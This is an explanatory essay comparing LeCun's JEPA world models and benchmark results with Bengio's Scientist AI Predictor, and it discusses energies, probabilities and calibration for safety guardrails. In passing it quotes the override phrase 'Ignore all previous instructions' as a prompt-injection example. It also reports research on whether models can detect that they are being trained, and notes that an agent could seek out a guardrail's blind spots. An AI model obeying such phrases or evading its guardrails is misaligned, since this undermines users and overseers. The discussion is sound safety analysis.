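A car approaching a fork may go left or right. If a JEPA has to make one prediction and the loss is the squared distance, the prediction that minimizes the expected loss is the average of the two outcomes, which corresponds to a car between the two roads. LeCun solves this by giving the predictor a latent variable, *z*. With *z* = 0 the predictor outputs the representation of a car on the left branch, and with *z* = 1 a car on the right. As *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains, varying *z* lets the model represent a set of possible futures without generating images.

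The latent variable can also cause a collapse. If *z* contains as many numbers as *s_y*, the predictor can ignore *x* and copy the answer from *z*, which gives every future an energy of zero. LeCun therefore wants *z* to carry as little information as possible, for example by allowing it only a few values. Even with only two possibilities at each step, there are about a thousand futures after ten steps and a million after twenty, so a planner would have to sample them or discard the unpromising ones.

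This part of the 2022 proposal has made little progress. LeWM has no latent variable and predicts a single future for each sequence of actions. A variational JEPA does represent several futures, but *From Generation to Simulation* reports that it has so far been verified only in theory and in toy experiments. This matters because LeCun considers uncertainty one of the hardest problems his proposal addresses, and a robot among people will constantly meet situations like the fork.

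To predict over longer time spans, LeCun proposed stacking JEPAs in a hierarchy (H-JEPA). The lower level makes detailed predictions over short periods. The upper level turns the lower level's representations into more abstract ones and predicts further ahead. A commuter, for example, thinks of the trip to work as driving to the station and catching a train. Driving to the station includes walking out of the house, which includes standing up and opening the door, and so on down to individual muscle movements. LeCun wants the system to learn these levels by itself, whereas most earlier hierarchical planning methods needed people to define the intermediate steps.

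Early versions of hierarchical planning with learned representations now exist. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), on self-driving cars, and *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026), on robot control, both cite work on it from 2026. But LeWM has only one level. Maes and colleagues write that its planning is still limited to short horizons, partly because errors accumulate as the model predicts from its own predictions. LeCun's formula for errors in language models describes much the same problem. To limit these errors, LeWM carries out the first few actions of a plan, then plans again from the new frame.

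### How the 2026 models perform

LeWM has 15 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours. Its loss has only two terms, the prediction loss and SIGReg. PLDM, an earlier JEPA for the same purpose, uses a seven-term loss based on VICReg and is harder to train. LeWM also plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, another model LeCun helped develop, which relies on a large pretrained image encoder.

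LeCun predicted in 2022 that a system trained on video would learn basic physics, such as that objects don't teleport. Maes and colleagues tested this by measuring LeWM's "surprise", the gap between its prediction and the next frame. When an object jumped to a random place, the surprise rose sharply in all three environments. When an object changed color, the increase was small and not statistically significant. This suggests that LeWM had learned something about how objects move, at least in very simple scenes.

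The other late-May preprint, *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun also co-wrote, is less encouraging. It presents a shared set of tests for world models, such as Push-T, in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position, and a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. The models were trained on recordings of expert behavior, and the table gives their success rates under familiar conditions.

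| Model | Push-T | Moving a cube |
|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 94% | 72% |
| DINO-WM | 92% | 86% |
| PLDM | 78% | 62% |
| Imitation of the expert, without a world model | 75% | 84% |

On the cube task, imitating the expert worked better than planning with LeWM. In a separate Push-T test, changing the color of the canvas cut LeWM's success rate from 50.8% to 6%, and changing the agent's color cut it to 12%. The new canvas color also cut PLDM's success rate from 50.8% to 6% and DINO-WM's from 20% to 10%. An earlier version of the benchmark, *stable-worldmodel-v1* (2026), found that DINO-WM's success rate dropped from 94% to 12% when it had to reach positions taken from random movements instead of expert ones.

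A JEPA is supposed to ignore irrelevant details such as the canvas color. But if the canvas looks the same in every training video, the training doesn't determine how the encoder will respond to a different canvas. More varied data might fix this, and Maes and colleagues suggest that better generalization may require both larger scale and changes to the architecture.

They also found that prediction error was a poor guide to whether a plan would work. Errors grew as conditions became less familiar, but the error levels of successful and failed plans largely overlapped. So a designer can't conclude from low energy alone that a plan is safe to carry out. Tech Times called the two May papers together the sharpest technical test yet of LeCun's approach. They fit together reasonably well, since the proof covers a well-behaved world and the benchmark shows how easily a model fails when the world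 changes.

LeWM lacks much of the wider 2022 architecture. It has no intrinsic cost, critic or configurator, and its memory is a short history of recent frames. LeCun had proposed a memory that the system could update piece by piece, so that moving a bottle from the kitchen to the dining room would change only the entries for the bottle and the two rooms. LeWM also has no goals of its own. A person gives it a picture of the desired result, and a search procedure looks for actions whose predicted outcome is close to that picture. Without the picture and the search, LeWM only predicts what would follow from an action and has no preference among the outcomes, which is close to what Bengio wants from his Predictor.

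## How Bengio's Predictor learns from contextualized statements

Bengio's Predictor would learn from sentences and output a single probability, whereas LeWM learns from video and outputs a list of numbers. Text covers subjects that no camera can record, such as the causes of a disease or the motives of a government, but people write it for their own purposes and much of it is false. Bengio aims to use text as evidence about the world without training the Predictor to imitate it.

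### From sources to statements

The Predictor works only with statements, which are sentences that are either true or false. "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" is a statement, although nobody knows yet whether it is true. LawZero uses this example to show how the Predictor takes a statement and returns a probability, such as 0.05. "Hello!" is not a statement, and neither is "Red is the best color", which only expresses a taste. Adding context turns either one into a statement, as in "Yoshua said 'Hello!'"

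Contextualization puts every record in the training set into one of two forms. A factual observation gives a direct measurement, a program's output, or a proven result. A communication act records what a particular source said, where, and when. Most text takes the second form, which is also the default. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a Flat Earth Society page claiming that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The training set records only that the Society made this claim in 2025, which is true whether or not the claim itself is.

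Fornasiere and colleagues imagine someone flooding the internet with the sentence "the Earth is flat". Each copy would make an ordinary language model more likely to repeat it. In a contextualized dataset, the copies would mostly provide information about the people who write such things. *AI Safety* (2026), a paper that places Scientist AI within a wider system of safety controls, applies the same distinction to products. The data records that someone claimed a product is safe, and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether it is.

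Commands are also contextualized, so the Predictor treats "Ignore all previous instructions" as a record that somebody wrote those words, not as an instruction to follow. LawZero therefore expects familiar tricks for manipulating language models to work less well, though Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could still target the program that contextualizes the statements.

Mistakes in that program could be serious, because the Predictor's target treats recorded observations as certain. If a false sentence is entered as a fact, no later evidence can correct it, since Bayes' rule never lowers a probability of 1. The line between facts and communication acts is also unclear. LawZero lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement, whereas Bengio and colleagues treat published scientific theories as communication acts, so that the Predictor need not treat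 the current consensus as true. Yet their example of a verified fact is that the Earth orbits the Sun. They expect occasional errors and recommend checks on data quality.

### What an assertion is worth

Suppose author A writes that a certain compound lowers blood pressure. Call this claim X. The data now include "A wrote X", but "X is true" is a latent variable, which means the data do not record it and the Predictor has to infer it.

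Say that X has a prior probability of 10%, and that A would assert it with probability 0.6 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false. Bayes' rule gives:

P(X is true, given that A wrote X) = (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 18%

The odds of X start at 1 to 9, or 10%. A is twice as likely to assert X when it is true as when it is false, so A's assertion doubles the odds to 2 to 9, or about 18%. If author B is equally reliable and reaches the same conclusion independently, the odds double again to 4 to 9, or about 31%. But if B merely copies whatever A writes, B's assertion adds nothing and the probability stays at 18%. If nine authors copied A, treating all ten assertions as independent would raise the probability to 99% when it should stay at 18%.

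An imitator would learn only how often people say X. For author A, that is 33% of the time, the denominator of the fraction above. A good imitator might also learn that an independent author B asserts X slightly more often, 35% of the time, when A has asserted it. It could use the truth of X internally to get this right, but none of its outputs would be the probability that X is true.

The truth of X helps explain what people write. Over many claims like X, two authors with nothing in common would both assert the claim 10.9% of the time (0.33 × 0.33). If both respond to the truth, they both assert it slightly more often, 11.7% of the time. A model that includes "X is true" as a common cause can explain the difference. Copying or a passing fashion for X could also explain it, so agreement alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

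### The Predictor and the Explainer

Given a query, the Predictor outputs *Q*(*y* | *x*), its estimate of the probability that statement *y* is true if *x* is. Its target is the posterior probability, which one could in principle compute by starting with a prior over causal models and updating on the entire dataset by Bayes' rule. These models are programs that specify how each variable depends on others, and the prior gives shorter programs more weight. Nobody can do this calculation exactly for a dataset of any interesting size, so a neural network has to learn to approximate the result.

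Bengio and colleagues require a loss that is zero when the Predictor matches the posterior on every query and positive otherwise, but they do not commit to a particular one. They describe training as removing inconsistencies. The blood-pressure example shows how that could work. If the Predictor gives X a probability of 10%, and gives "A wrote X" a probability of 60% if X is true and 30% if X is false, it has to give "A wrote X" an overall probability of 33%. If it gives 50% instead, at least one of the four numbers is wrong, and training can adjust all of them. A record of what A wrote can therefore change the Predictor's estimate of X, even though no record states whether X is true.

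This only happens if X itself is considered during training. A model could otherwise attribute the record entirely to A's tendency to write such things. The second trained component, the Explainer, is meant to prevent this. It proposes latent statements that might account for the evidence, and whenever a source asserts X, it must include "X is true" among them. X need not be the right explanation, but the Predictor must assign it a probability and check that probability against everything else.

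The Explainer can also help answer queries after training. The network can answer directly, which is fast but may produce incoherent answers. Bengio and colleagues compare this to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's "System 1", or intuition. In the slower "System 2" mode, the Explainer proposes several sets of latent statements, the Predictor estimates how likely they are and what follows from them, and the system averages the results. For a mathematical conjecture, one latent statement might be a proof sketch, which would justify more confidence than a direct guess if its steps hold up.

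In the example of the two authors, suppose that before seeing what B wrote, the Predictor assigns equal probability to B copying A and B working independently. A copier always agrees with A, while an independent author usually would not, so B's agreement raises the probability of copying from 50% to 74%. The answer for X is then an average of 18% (if B copied A) and 31% (if B worked independently), weighted 74 to 26, or about 21%. The system can also show the user which latent statements it considered, so the user could see that the answer depends on whether B copied A, and check.

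But if the Explainer never suggested copying, the average could be 31%. Fornasiere and colleagues, who call roughly the same component the generator, argue that it need not be trustworthy, because a neutral estimator evaluates whatever it produces. This protects well against false suggestions but less well against omissions. The rule about X guarantees that the Explainer will suggest one relevant hypothesis, but whether it suggests others depends on its training.

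### Whether "true" will mean true

LeCun's predictor also has a latent variable, but it is a list of numbers with no assigned meaning, whereas Bengio wants latent variables that people can read. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, he presents this as a way around the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which Paul Christiano and colleagues raised. A model may have inferred something important about the world, such as the hidden cause of an event, and still be unable to answer questions about it because its training data contained no examples of such answers. If the latent variables are sentences, a user can ask about them in the same language as everything else.

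A variable labeled "X is true" could still come to represent something like "respected people say X". Bengio and colleagues expect the pressure to find short explanations to prevent this. If a compound has some property, that fact helps explain laboratory measurements, papers in several languages and the advice of doctors who have never met. A model without the fact would need a separate explanation for each. Two contradictory claims can also both be accurately recorded, but they can't both be true, so facts constrain one another in a way that records of claims don't. The same words describe both the fact and the content of the claim, so a model that gave them a different meaning when they describe the fact would have to store the difference, which would make its explanation longer.

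This argument is convincing where people's claims are regularly checked against measurements. Trials have shown that respected people were wrong about some drugs, so a variable that tracked what respected people say would fit the combined data badly. The argument is weaker in fields where nearly all the evidence consists of people's statements. What historians or political commentators write may depend as much on their training and loyalties as on what happened, so a variable that tracked their consensus might predict the text as well as one that tracked the truth.

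Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that most data outside mathematics and formal science consist of communication acts, and they rely on generalization to address this difficulty. The Predictor would learn how factual sentences behave in well-measured fields and apply this to other fields, much as a reader can understand a new sentence made of familiar words. The rule about the Explainer helps by giving the Predictor some practice with factual sentences in every field, even where the data contain no verified answers. The paper presents both the compression argument and this kind of generalization as assumptions that still need testing.

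It also proposes that researchers compare the Predictor's answers to "X is true" and "A said X", check that its answers stay the same under paraphrase or translation, and try factual questions in fields where the training data were mostly claims. The first two tests would catch a model that confuses the two kinds of sentence, but a model that always reported expert opinion could still pass them. The third would be more revealing if the researchers could check the Predictor's answers against verified ones that they had kept out of the training data.

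Some claims have no verified answer to withhold. A sentence such as "torture is wrong" enters the data as something a person said, so no one has to decide whether moral claims can be true or false. But this means the accuracy argument doesn't show that the Predictor will get moral questions right. The argument also doesn't cover knowledge that the network can't put into words, so Bengio and colleagues describe the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) as only partly solved.

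### The accuracy claims and their conditions

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if its answers reflect the posterior and aren't chosen strategically, so an honest Predictor can still be wrong. In the blood-pressure example, the honest answer after two independent assertions is 31%, even if the compound works perfectly. More computation can help the Predictor approximate the posterior, but the posterior itself can get closer to the truth only with more or better evidence.

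Their main claim is that, with enough data and computation, the Predictor's estimates will approach the ideal posterior on statements whose truth follows from the data. Most interesting statements, such as those about another person's intentions, can't be deduced with certainty. For these, they claim that the Predictor's estimates can show whether the posterior is above or below some threshold, provided there is a margin for error. For example, if an estimate of 5% is within two percentage points of the posterior, the posterior is at most 7%. A guardrail that blocks actions with a 10% risk of harm could use such an estimate.

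They also claim that unjustified confidence will become rare. With one choice of thresholds, the Predictor fails a query if it assigns a probability above 95% when the posterior is below 90%, or below 5% when the posterior is above 10%. They prove that the share of such failures falls toward zero as training continues. The proof takes only a few lines because it assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the queries people actually ask. Whether a real network would satisfy that assumption is an empirical question. Even then, the result concerns only the share of queries that fail, so the Predictor could be badly overconfident about something unusual.

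The argument also rests on assumptions about the world and the data. At least one causal model that the system can express must be correct, and the data must eventually contain enough information to identify what matters. The data must not have been selected to produce a particular effect, and the causal laws behind past events must govern future ones. The last assumption is reasonable for physics but harder to accept for financial markets, where people change their behavior once they learn the pattern.

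A more practical worry is that contextualizing statements would make the Predictor less capable than a language model. Bengio and colleagues reply that contextualization adds information without removing any. One could even recover next-token prediction by asking the Predictor how probable it is that each possible token comes next. A good enough Predictor would therefore have the same knowledge available as a language model, but training one might take more resources, and the paper reports no experiment on this.

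### From the 2025 proposal to a working system

Bengio and his colleagues first proposed Scientist AI in 2025 as a world model that generated theories to explain the data and an inference machine that used those theories to answer questions. In the 2026 version, the Explainer extracts only the parts of the world model relevant to a query, so nobody has to write down a complete theory before asking a question. The change also means that only the Predictor needs to be honest, because it supplies all the probabilities and the Explainer only proposes statements.

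Much of the new design is still a specification, and the paper describes what contextualization must achieve without giving a finished algorithm for it. This gap is large because the program would have to process an enormous amount of text and identify who is speaking, what they are claiming and whether anyone has verified it. A language model could do much of this work, but it might introduce its own errors into data that are supposed to be error-free.

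Bengio and colleagues also rule out starting the Predictor from an existing language model, because that model's tendency to imitate would carry over. LawZero would have to train the network from random weights, at considerable expense. Bengio's team suggests a cheaper experiment, fine-tuning a language model on contextualized data to see whether it reasons more accurately and behaves more safely. A good result would be encouraging but would not test the full proposal.

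LawZero had not listed a result of this kind by late November 2026. The only experiment in the papers on its research page tested existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity during one sentence, either by switching off some of the activity or by adding random noise, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. All the models could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn to distinguish the two disturbances from examples in the prompt. Developers sometimes switch off activity during training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could detect from this that it is being trained. This matters for safety, but it provides no evidence about whether a Predictor can separate truth from assertion.

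LawZero's July press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), also offered a formal argument and proposed experiments. Later that month, Nvidia donated computing resources that LawZero (2026) said would be essential for training and evaluating the core components at scale. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027 and use them first to check the actions of other companies' AI systems.

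## Energies and probabilities as grounds for trust

A safety check is used to determine whether a proposed action is safe enough to carry out. LeCun's world model would provide energies for this check, and Bengio's Predictor would provide probabilities. Both can be used to rank outcomes by plausibility, but only probabilities also measure how often an outcome should occur, on the same scale for every question.

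### From energies to probabilities

In LeCun's world model, "energy" measures how badly a future fits the observations, while in his cost module it measures how undesirable that future is. A likely crash therefore has low energy in the world model and high energy in the cost module. Only the world model's energy is related to how likely the crash is.

The usual way to turn energies into probabilities is the Gibbs distribution, which comes from statistical physics:

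P(*y*) = exp(−*bE*(*y*)) / *Z*

Here *E*(*y*) is the energy of outcome *y*, and *b* is a positive number that sets how strongly differences in energy affect the probabilities. *Z* is the sum of exp(−*bE*) over all possible outcomes, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose an action has three possible outcomes with energies 1, 2 and 4, and the third is an injury.

| Outcome | Energy | Probability if *b* = 1 | Probability if *b* = 2 |
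|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 1 | 70.5% | 87.9% |
| Harmless failure | 2 | 25.9% | 11.9% |
| Injury | 4 | 3.5% | 0.2% |

The ranking is the same in both columns, but a guardrail that blocks actions with more than a 1% risk of injury would block this one if *b* is 1 and allow it if *b* is 2. The energies do not determine which value is right. Doubling every energy has the same effect as doubling *b*, and training that only has to get the order right could produce either the original energies or the doubled ones.

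Language models use the same formula to turn their scores for possible tokens into probabilities. Their "temperature" setting is 1/*b*, and changing it makes the text more or less varied without changing which token ranks first. The probabilities add up to 1 at every temperature, so adding up to 1 doesn't show that they are calibrated. Engineers can choose *b* by comparing the probabilities with how often the outcomes occur, but a value that works in ordinary situations may not work in unusual ones.

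### Why LeCun starts from energies

In his 2022 paper, LeCun treats the energy as the fundamental object. He accepts that the Gibbs formula can easily turn many energy-based models into probabilistic ones, but sees no need to do so in general.

LeCun's main objection to probabilities concerns *Z*. For text, a computer can calculate *Z* at every step because it is a sum over the model's vocabulary, but for video the sum would cover every possible clip. Even a single grayscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has about 10^24,082 possible versions. He concludes that a normalized distribution is infeasible for such data. A model that only scores how well a proposed continuation fits doesn't need to compute *Z*.

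Some methods avoid computing *Z*, including generative flow networks, which come from Bengio's own research. Such a network builds an object, such as a molecule, piece by piece. It is trained to make the probability of producing each object proportional to a positive score. If the score is exp(−*bE*), where someone still has to choose *b*, a perfectly trained network samples from the Gibbs distribution without anyone adding up all the possibilities. In the example above, with *b* = 1, about 3.5% of its samples would be injuries.

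Choosing a plan does not require *Z* either if the world model predicts one future for each plan, because LeCun's planner can find the actions with the lowest total cost by comparing plans. If a plan could turn out in several ways, the planner has to weigh the outcomes, and the weights depend on *b*. Suppose the injury in the example has a cost of 100, the other two outcomes have a cost of 0, and a safe detour always has a cost of 1. With *b* = 1, the risky plan has an expected cost of 3.5, so the detour is better. With *b* = 2, the risky plan's expected cost falls to 0.2, so it becomes the better choice.

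LeCun's design does contain probabilities, but they apply to a small latent variable, *z*, instead of to whole videos. To plan under uncertainty, the system samples values of *z*, such as which branch of a fork a car will take, from a Gibbs distribution. The energy in that distribution is the regularizer, the penalty that limits how much information *z* carries. The planner predicts a future for each sample and minimizes the average cost, or a combination of the average and the variance if it should avoid risk.

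These probabilities are only as accurate as the regularizer. LeCun writes that it should ideally represent the log of the prior probability of each value of *z*, and suggests a module could learn suitable distributions. He also allows a fixed bell curve. With a fixed curve, the sampled futures match real frequencies only if training has led the predictor to assign each future the right share of the area under the curve.

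Sampling is also a poor way to find rare dangers. If an action has a 0.1% chance of causing an injury, a planner that samples 100 futures will miss the injury about 90% of the time. The planner would need about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing the injury at least once.

For games and other contests, LeCun suggests searching for the latent values that maximize the cost. A planner could use the same idea for safety and choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. It would need no frequencies, but it would need a rule for which outcomes are plausible enough to count. In the example, an energy limit of 3 would exclude the injury and a limit of 5 would include it, so this approach also has the problem of scale.

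Ranking outcomes by energy can even put them in the wrong order, because LeCun's model uses only the lowest-energy value of *z* for each outcome and doesn't count the other ways it could happen. Suppose a safe outcome can happen in one way, with energy 1, and an accident can happen in ten ways, each with energy 1.5. The lowest-energy rule favors the safe outcome. But if *b* is 1, adding up the probabilities of all the ways gives the accident a probability of 86%. This matters for safety because complicated plans often have one way to succeed and many ways to fail.

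### Why Bengio wants probabilities

A guardrail has to consider both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. A 1% risk of a scratched table may be acceptable when a 1% risk of a fatal accident is not. To apply such rules across many kinds of action, the guardrail needs numbers that mean the same thing everywhere. A 1% risk means the same thing in a household robot and a chemistry program if both systems are calibrated, but an energy of 4 could correspond to very different risks in the two systems.

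Probabilities can also account for ignorance about the model itself. The posterior that Bengio and colleagues aim for is a weighted average over many causal models. Suppose one model has a weight of 90% and predicts a 0.1% risk of harm, while another has a weight of 10% and predicts a 30% risk. The posterior risk is about 3.1%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit would block the action. It would have allowed the action if the system had kept only the better-supported model.

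LeCun lists seven sources of uncertainty, from true randomness in the world to a model trained on too little data. But his latent variable mainly represents what a given model cannot predict, and he does not explain in the paper how the planner should account for the possibility that the model is wrong.

The scaffold can also withhold the answer when the Predictor is too uncertain. Bengio and colleagues describe a version that returns "True" if the probability is close enough to 1, "False" if it is close enough to 0, and "Unknown" otherwise. This helps a person decide whether to rely on the system, but it still doesn't distinguish between different kinds of uncertainty. A probability of 50% can mean that the system has a perfect model of a fair coin or that it has no information about the question.

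A guardrail also needs a margin for the gap between the Predictor's estimate and the posterior. Bengio and colleagues leave measuring this gap to future work. Until someone measures it, designers will have to guess how large the margin should be.

### What calibration leaves out

Calibration is a property of averages, so a calibrated system can still make serious mistakes. Suppose a guardrail assigns a 1% risk of harm to each of 10,000 actions. The true risk is 0.1% for 9,900 of them and 90% for the other 100. About 100 actions will cause harm, as the guardrail predicted, but about 90 of those will be among the 100 very dangerous actions, which the guardrail could not tell apart from the rest.

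Bengio and colleagues recognize this, so they also want unjustified confidence to become rare. But their proof does not rule out a few confident errors on unusual questions, and an agent that searches for actions the guardrail will allow could be good at finding those errors.

The posterior can also be wrong because it depends on the prior. Suppose a request to an AI system has a feature that is ten times as common in attacks as in innocent requests. If the prior probability of an attack is 1 in 1,000, the posterior is just under 1%, and a guardrail with a 1% limit lets the request through. If the prior is 1 in 50, the posterior is 17%. Both calculations follow Bayes' rule, and both posteriors would be honest in Bengio's sense.

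The prior therefore causes some of the same trouble for Bengio as *b* does for LeCun. The difference is that more data should gradually correct a bad prior, at least if the prior does not rule out the truth. This helps less with rare catastrophes, where the guardrail matters most, than with common events, for which there are plenty of data.

Still, people can check a probability against what happens. If the Predictor gives 1,000 actions a 1% risk each and 50 of them cause harm, something is wrong with the Predictor. An energy of 4 doesn't, on its own, correspond to any expected rate of harm. A designer could test whether high-energy outcomes are rarer than low-energy ones, but would have to convert the energies into probabilities to find out whether a particular risk limit is safe.

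### Probabilistic versions of JEPA

The two approaches are more similar than their vocabulary suggests. Huang shows in *VJEPA* (2026) that training a JEPA on squared error amounts to fitting a bell curve of fixed width around its prediction. In the Gibbs formula, an energy equal to the squared distance gives a bell curve with variance 1/(2*b*), and the normalizing constant *Z* has a simple formula. So LeCun's objection to normalization is much weaker for JEPA's representations than for raw video, as long as designers accept a simple family of distributions.

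A fixed width treats every prediction as equally uncertain, whether a car is parked or approaching a fork. Variational JEPA (VJEPA) instead learns a distribution over future representations, so the uncertainty can vary. In a toy experiment, Huang found that it ignored strong but irrelevant noise that misled models trained to reconstruct their input. *Var-JEPA* (2026) makes the encoders probabilistic too. It trains the whole system with a single objective that includes reconstructing the input, which LeCun designed JEPA to avoid.

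At a fork in the road, a single bell curve still has the same problem as the plain JEPA. Its center may fall between the two roads, in what *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) describes as an empty region between valid outcomes. A wider curve covers both roads, but also everything between them.

*MDN-VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) combines several bell curves, each with its own center, width and probability. In a simple test with two possible outcomes, its probabilities were off by an average of 1.2 percentage points. Its advantage over a single curve depended on how different the outcomes were, and the single curve did just as well when they nearly overlapped.

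A second test measured how this affects planning. A simulated robot had to get past an obstacle, and the same action could take the robot above or below it, with some random variation along the way. Huang compared planners that used different descriptions of the future.

| What the planner used | Collisions | Average path length |
|---|---|---|
| The average future from the mixture | 55.6% | 1.20 |
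| The full mixture | 0.25% | 1.16 |
| A single bell curve | 0.00% | 1.45 |
| Separate paths with no spread around them | 6.0% | 1.16 |
| The simulator's true probabilities | 0.18% | 1.16 |

The first two planners used the same trained model. The first crashed more than half the time because an average path can look safe even when one of the real paths hits the obstacle. The planner that used a single bell curve took a detour about 25% longer than necessary because the curve represented the space between the two paths as likely.

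This is good evidence that a planner should keep the whole distribution, but it does not show that the planner needs accurate probabilities. In the version Huang used for planning, the probabilities of the two paths were off by an average of 5.4 percentage points, yet the planner did almost as well as one with the true probabilities. Probabilities with errors that large would be useless to a guardrail with a 1% limit. The result gives some support to LeCun's view that planning needs less than full calibration, though only in a task where a safe route was available.

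The same experiment is a warning for Bengio, who wants to train the Predictor by removing inconsistencies. Huang added a penalty for disagreement between a direct forecast of the whole path and one built up step by step. The penalty reduced the disagreement by about 22%, but the average error in the path probabilities had been only 1.6 points without it. Huang points out that two forecasts can agree and both be wrong. Bengio's loss is supposed to reach zero only at the correct posterior, so a perfectly trained Predictor would not have this problem, but a partly trained one could.

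All of this took place in small simulations. In the planning test, the model received the robot's state directly instead of learning a representation from images, so the result doesn't show whether a learned encoder would preserve the safety-relevant differences between possible futures.

### Recovering a density from the encoder

Researchers have also looked for probabilities in JEPAs that were not trained to produce them. *Gaussian Embeddings* (Balestriero, Ballas and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-wrote, showed that an ideally trained JEPA has to learn the density of its training data, meaning how common different kinds of input are. The argument depends on the representations having a Gaussian distribution, which Balestriero and LeCun later made an explicit training target in LeJEPA.

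To spread its representations out in this way, the encoder has to stretch regions where the data are crowded and compress those where they are sparse. If one region is ten times as crowded as another of the same size, the encoder must stretch it about ten times as much. The researchers can therefore estimate the density at an input by measuring how much a small change in the input changes the representation. Their measure, JEPA-SCORE, adds up the logs of the stretching factors in different directions. It gives the log of the density up to an unknown constant, so it is effectively an energy with the sign reversed.

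On artificial data with a known density, the correlation between JEPA-SCORE and the true log density ranged from 0.64 to 0.94. More data usually raised the correlation, but with 256-dimensional inputs it fell from 0.82 with 512 samples to 0.76 with 4,096. These correlations are useful for ranking inputs, but small errors in the log density can be large errors in the density itself, since an error of 2 changes the density by a factor of about seven.

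For large image models, Balestriero and colleagues had no true density to compare with, so they checked whether the scores looked reasonable. Pictures of galaxies scored much lower than the everyday photographs in ImageNet. Among pictures of birds, flying birds scored high and sitting birds scored low. The score can also require a lot of computation. *Beyond Generative Priors* (2026) notes that the matrix of stretching factors is often too large for an exact calculation. For a color image of 224 by 224 pixels and a representation of 768 numbers, the matrix has about 116 million entries.

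JEPA-SCORE could still give LeCun's design something like Bengio's "Unknown". A robot could stop and ask for help when its surroundings look unlike anything in its training data, as with the recolored canvases that LeWM failed on. But how familiar a scene is doesn't determine whether it is safe. A busy road is common in driving videos, and the score would not show whether a child is about to run into it.

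To estimate that risk, a planner needs a probability for the future event and a way to recognize the event in its predictions. Recognizing a collision was easy in Huang's simulation, because the model predicted positions, and collisions can be calculated from those. With a learned representation, somebody would have to train a detector to tell from a list of numbers whether a child has been hit, and the detector's errors would add to those of the forecast. A user of Bengio's Predictor could ask about the child in a sentence, but would depend on the Predictor interpreting the words as intended.

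## Whether a world model can be learned without acting

A planner and a guardrail both have to predict what an action will cause. People learn much of this by acting, for instance by pushing things and seeing what happens. If machines could learn it only by acting, Bengio's plan would face a serious problem, because the system would need a way to act and a reason to try one thing instead of another. Like Bengio, LeCun wants machines to learn mostly by observation.

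### Five ways to gather information

In his 2022 paper, LeCun lists five modes in which a system can gather information about the world.

| Mode | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passive observation | Receives a stream of video, sound or other data | A fixed camera above a street |
| Active foveation | Chooses where to focus within the stream | Zooming in on one car |
| Passive agency | Watches another agent act | A video of someone cooking |
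| Active egomotion | Moves its sensors without disturbing much | Driving a camera around a parked car |
| Active agency | Acts and observes the results | Pushing a cup to see if it tips over |

LeCun thinks a system could, in principle, work out the laws of motion by observation alone. He points to infants, who learn a good deal about objects in their first months with very little direct intervention of their own. But he adds that efficient training may require more active methods, because passive data may not cover enough of a complex environment. He says "the main open question" is how much a system can learn from each way of gathering data.

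A system that chooses what to look at needs some basis for choosing. LeCun suggests drives such as curiosity, which would steer it toward situations where its world model is inexact or uncertain. He would put these drives in the intrinsic cost, alongside the machine's equivalents of pain and hunger. He also suggests a drive to take actions with an observable effect, so that the world model learns from more varied situations. In his design, the system's goals help to build its world model, whereas Bengio wants to build the model without such goals.

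### Why observation can fall short

Suppose a camera records two lights, X and Y, on a machine that nobody touches. X is on half the time, and Y matches X 80% of the time. X might cause Y through a slightly faulty sensor that reads X and switches Y to match, or the sensor might read Y and switch X to match.

| | If X causes Y | If Y causes X |
|---|---|---|
| Both lights on in the recordings | 40% | 40% |
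| Both lights off | 40% | 40% |
| Only X on | 10% | 10% |
| Only Y on | 10% | 10% |
| Y on when somebody forces X on | 80% | 50% |

The recordings look the same in both cases, so we could not tell which light is the cause however many more we collected. The two explanations differ only in what happens when somebody intervenes. If X causes Y, forcing X on makes Y come on 80% of the time, but if Y causes X, Y stays at 50%.

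Bengio's Predictor would face the same limit. If its prior gives the two explanations equal weight, no number of recordings will change that. It should then estimate a 65% chance that Y will be on when somebody forces X on, halfway between the two explanations' predictions. A few experiments would help far more than further recordings. If somebody forced X on 20 times and Y came on 16 times, the odds that X is the cause would rise from even to about 47 to 1.

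*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) relates this problem to the causal hierarchy theorem. Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved the theorem, which states that observational data are almost never enough to answer every question about interventions.

Observers can sometimes get around the problem. If X always comes on a second before Y, then Y can't be the cause, although a hidden component could still be switching both. An accidental fault can also reveal the cause. Suppose one raises the share of time that Y is on from 50% to 90%. If Y causes X, X will now be on 74% of the time, but if X causes Y, X will stay at 50%. An observer who knows that the fault directly affected only Y can therefore tell the two cases apart.

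A system that watches other agents sees many such disturbances, but people usually have reasons for what they do. Drivers turn on their wipers when it rains, so a system that only watched cars might conclude that wipers cause rain. Experimenters avoid this mistake by choosing actions at random, as in a clinical trial.

### V-JEPA 2

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that LeCun helped develop at Meta. The system learned mostly from video and then controlled real robot arms.

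In the first stage, a JEPA with up to a billion parameters learned from 22 million videos and images, including more than a million hours of video. It learned by predicting representations of parts the researchers had hidden. The data did not include anyone's actions as a separate signal, but much of the footage shows people doing things. Nearly a third of the training examples came from YouTube tutorials, so this stage included a lot of what LeCun calls passive agency.

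The model became good at predicting what people would do next. The researchers showed it kitchen videos that stopped one second before the next action. A classifier using the model's representations included the right action in its top five predictions 39.7% of the time, averaged across types of action, a 44% relative improvement on the previous best model.
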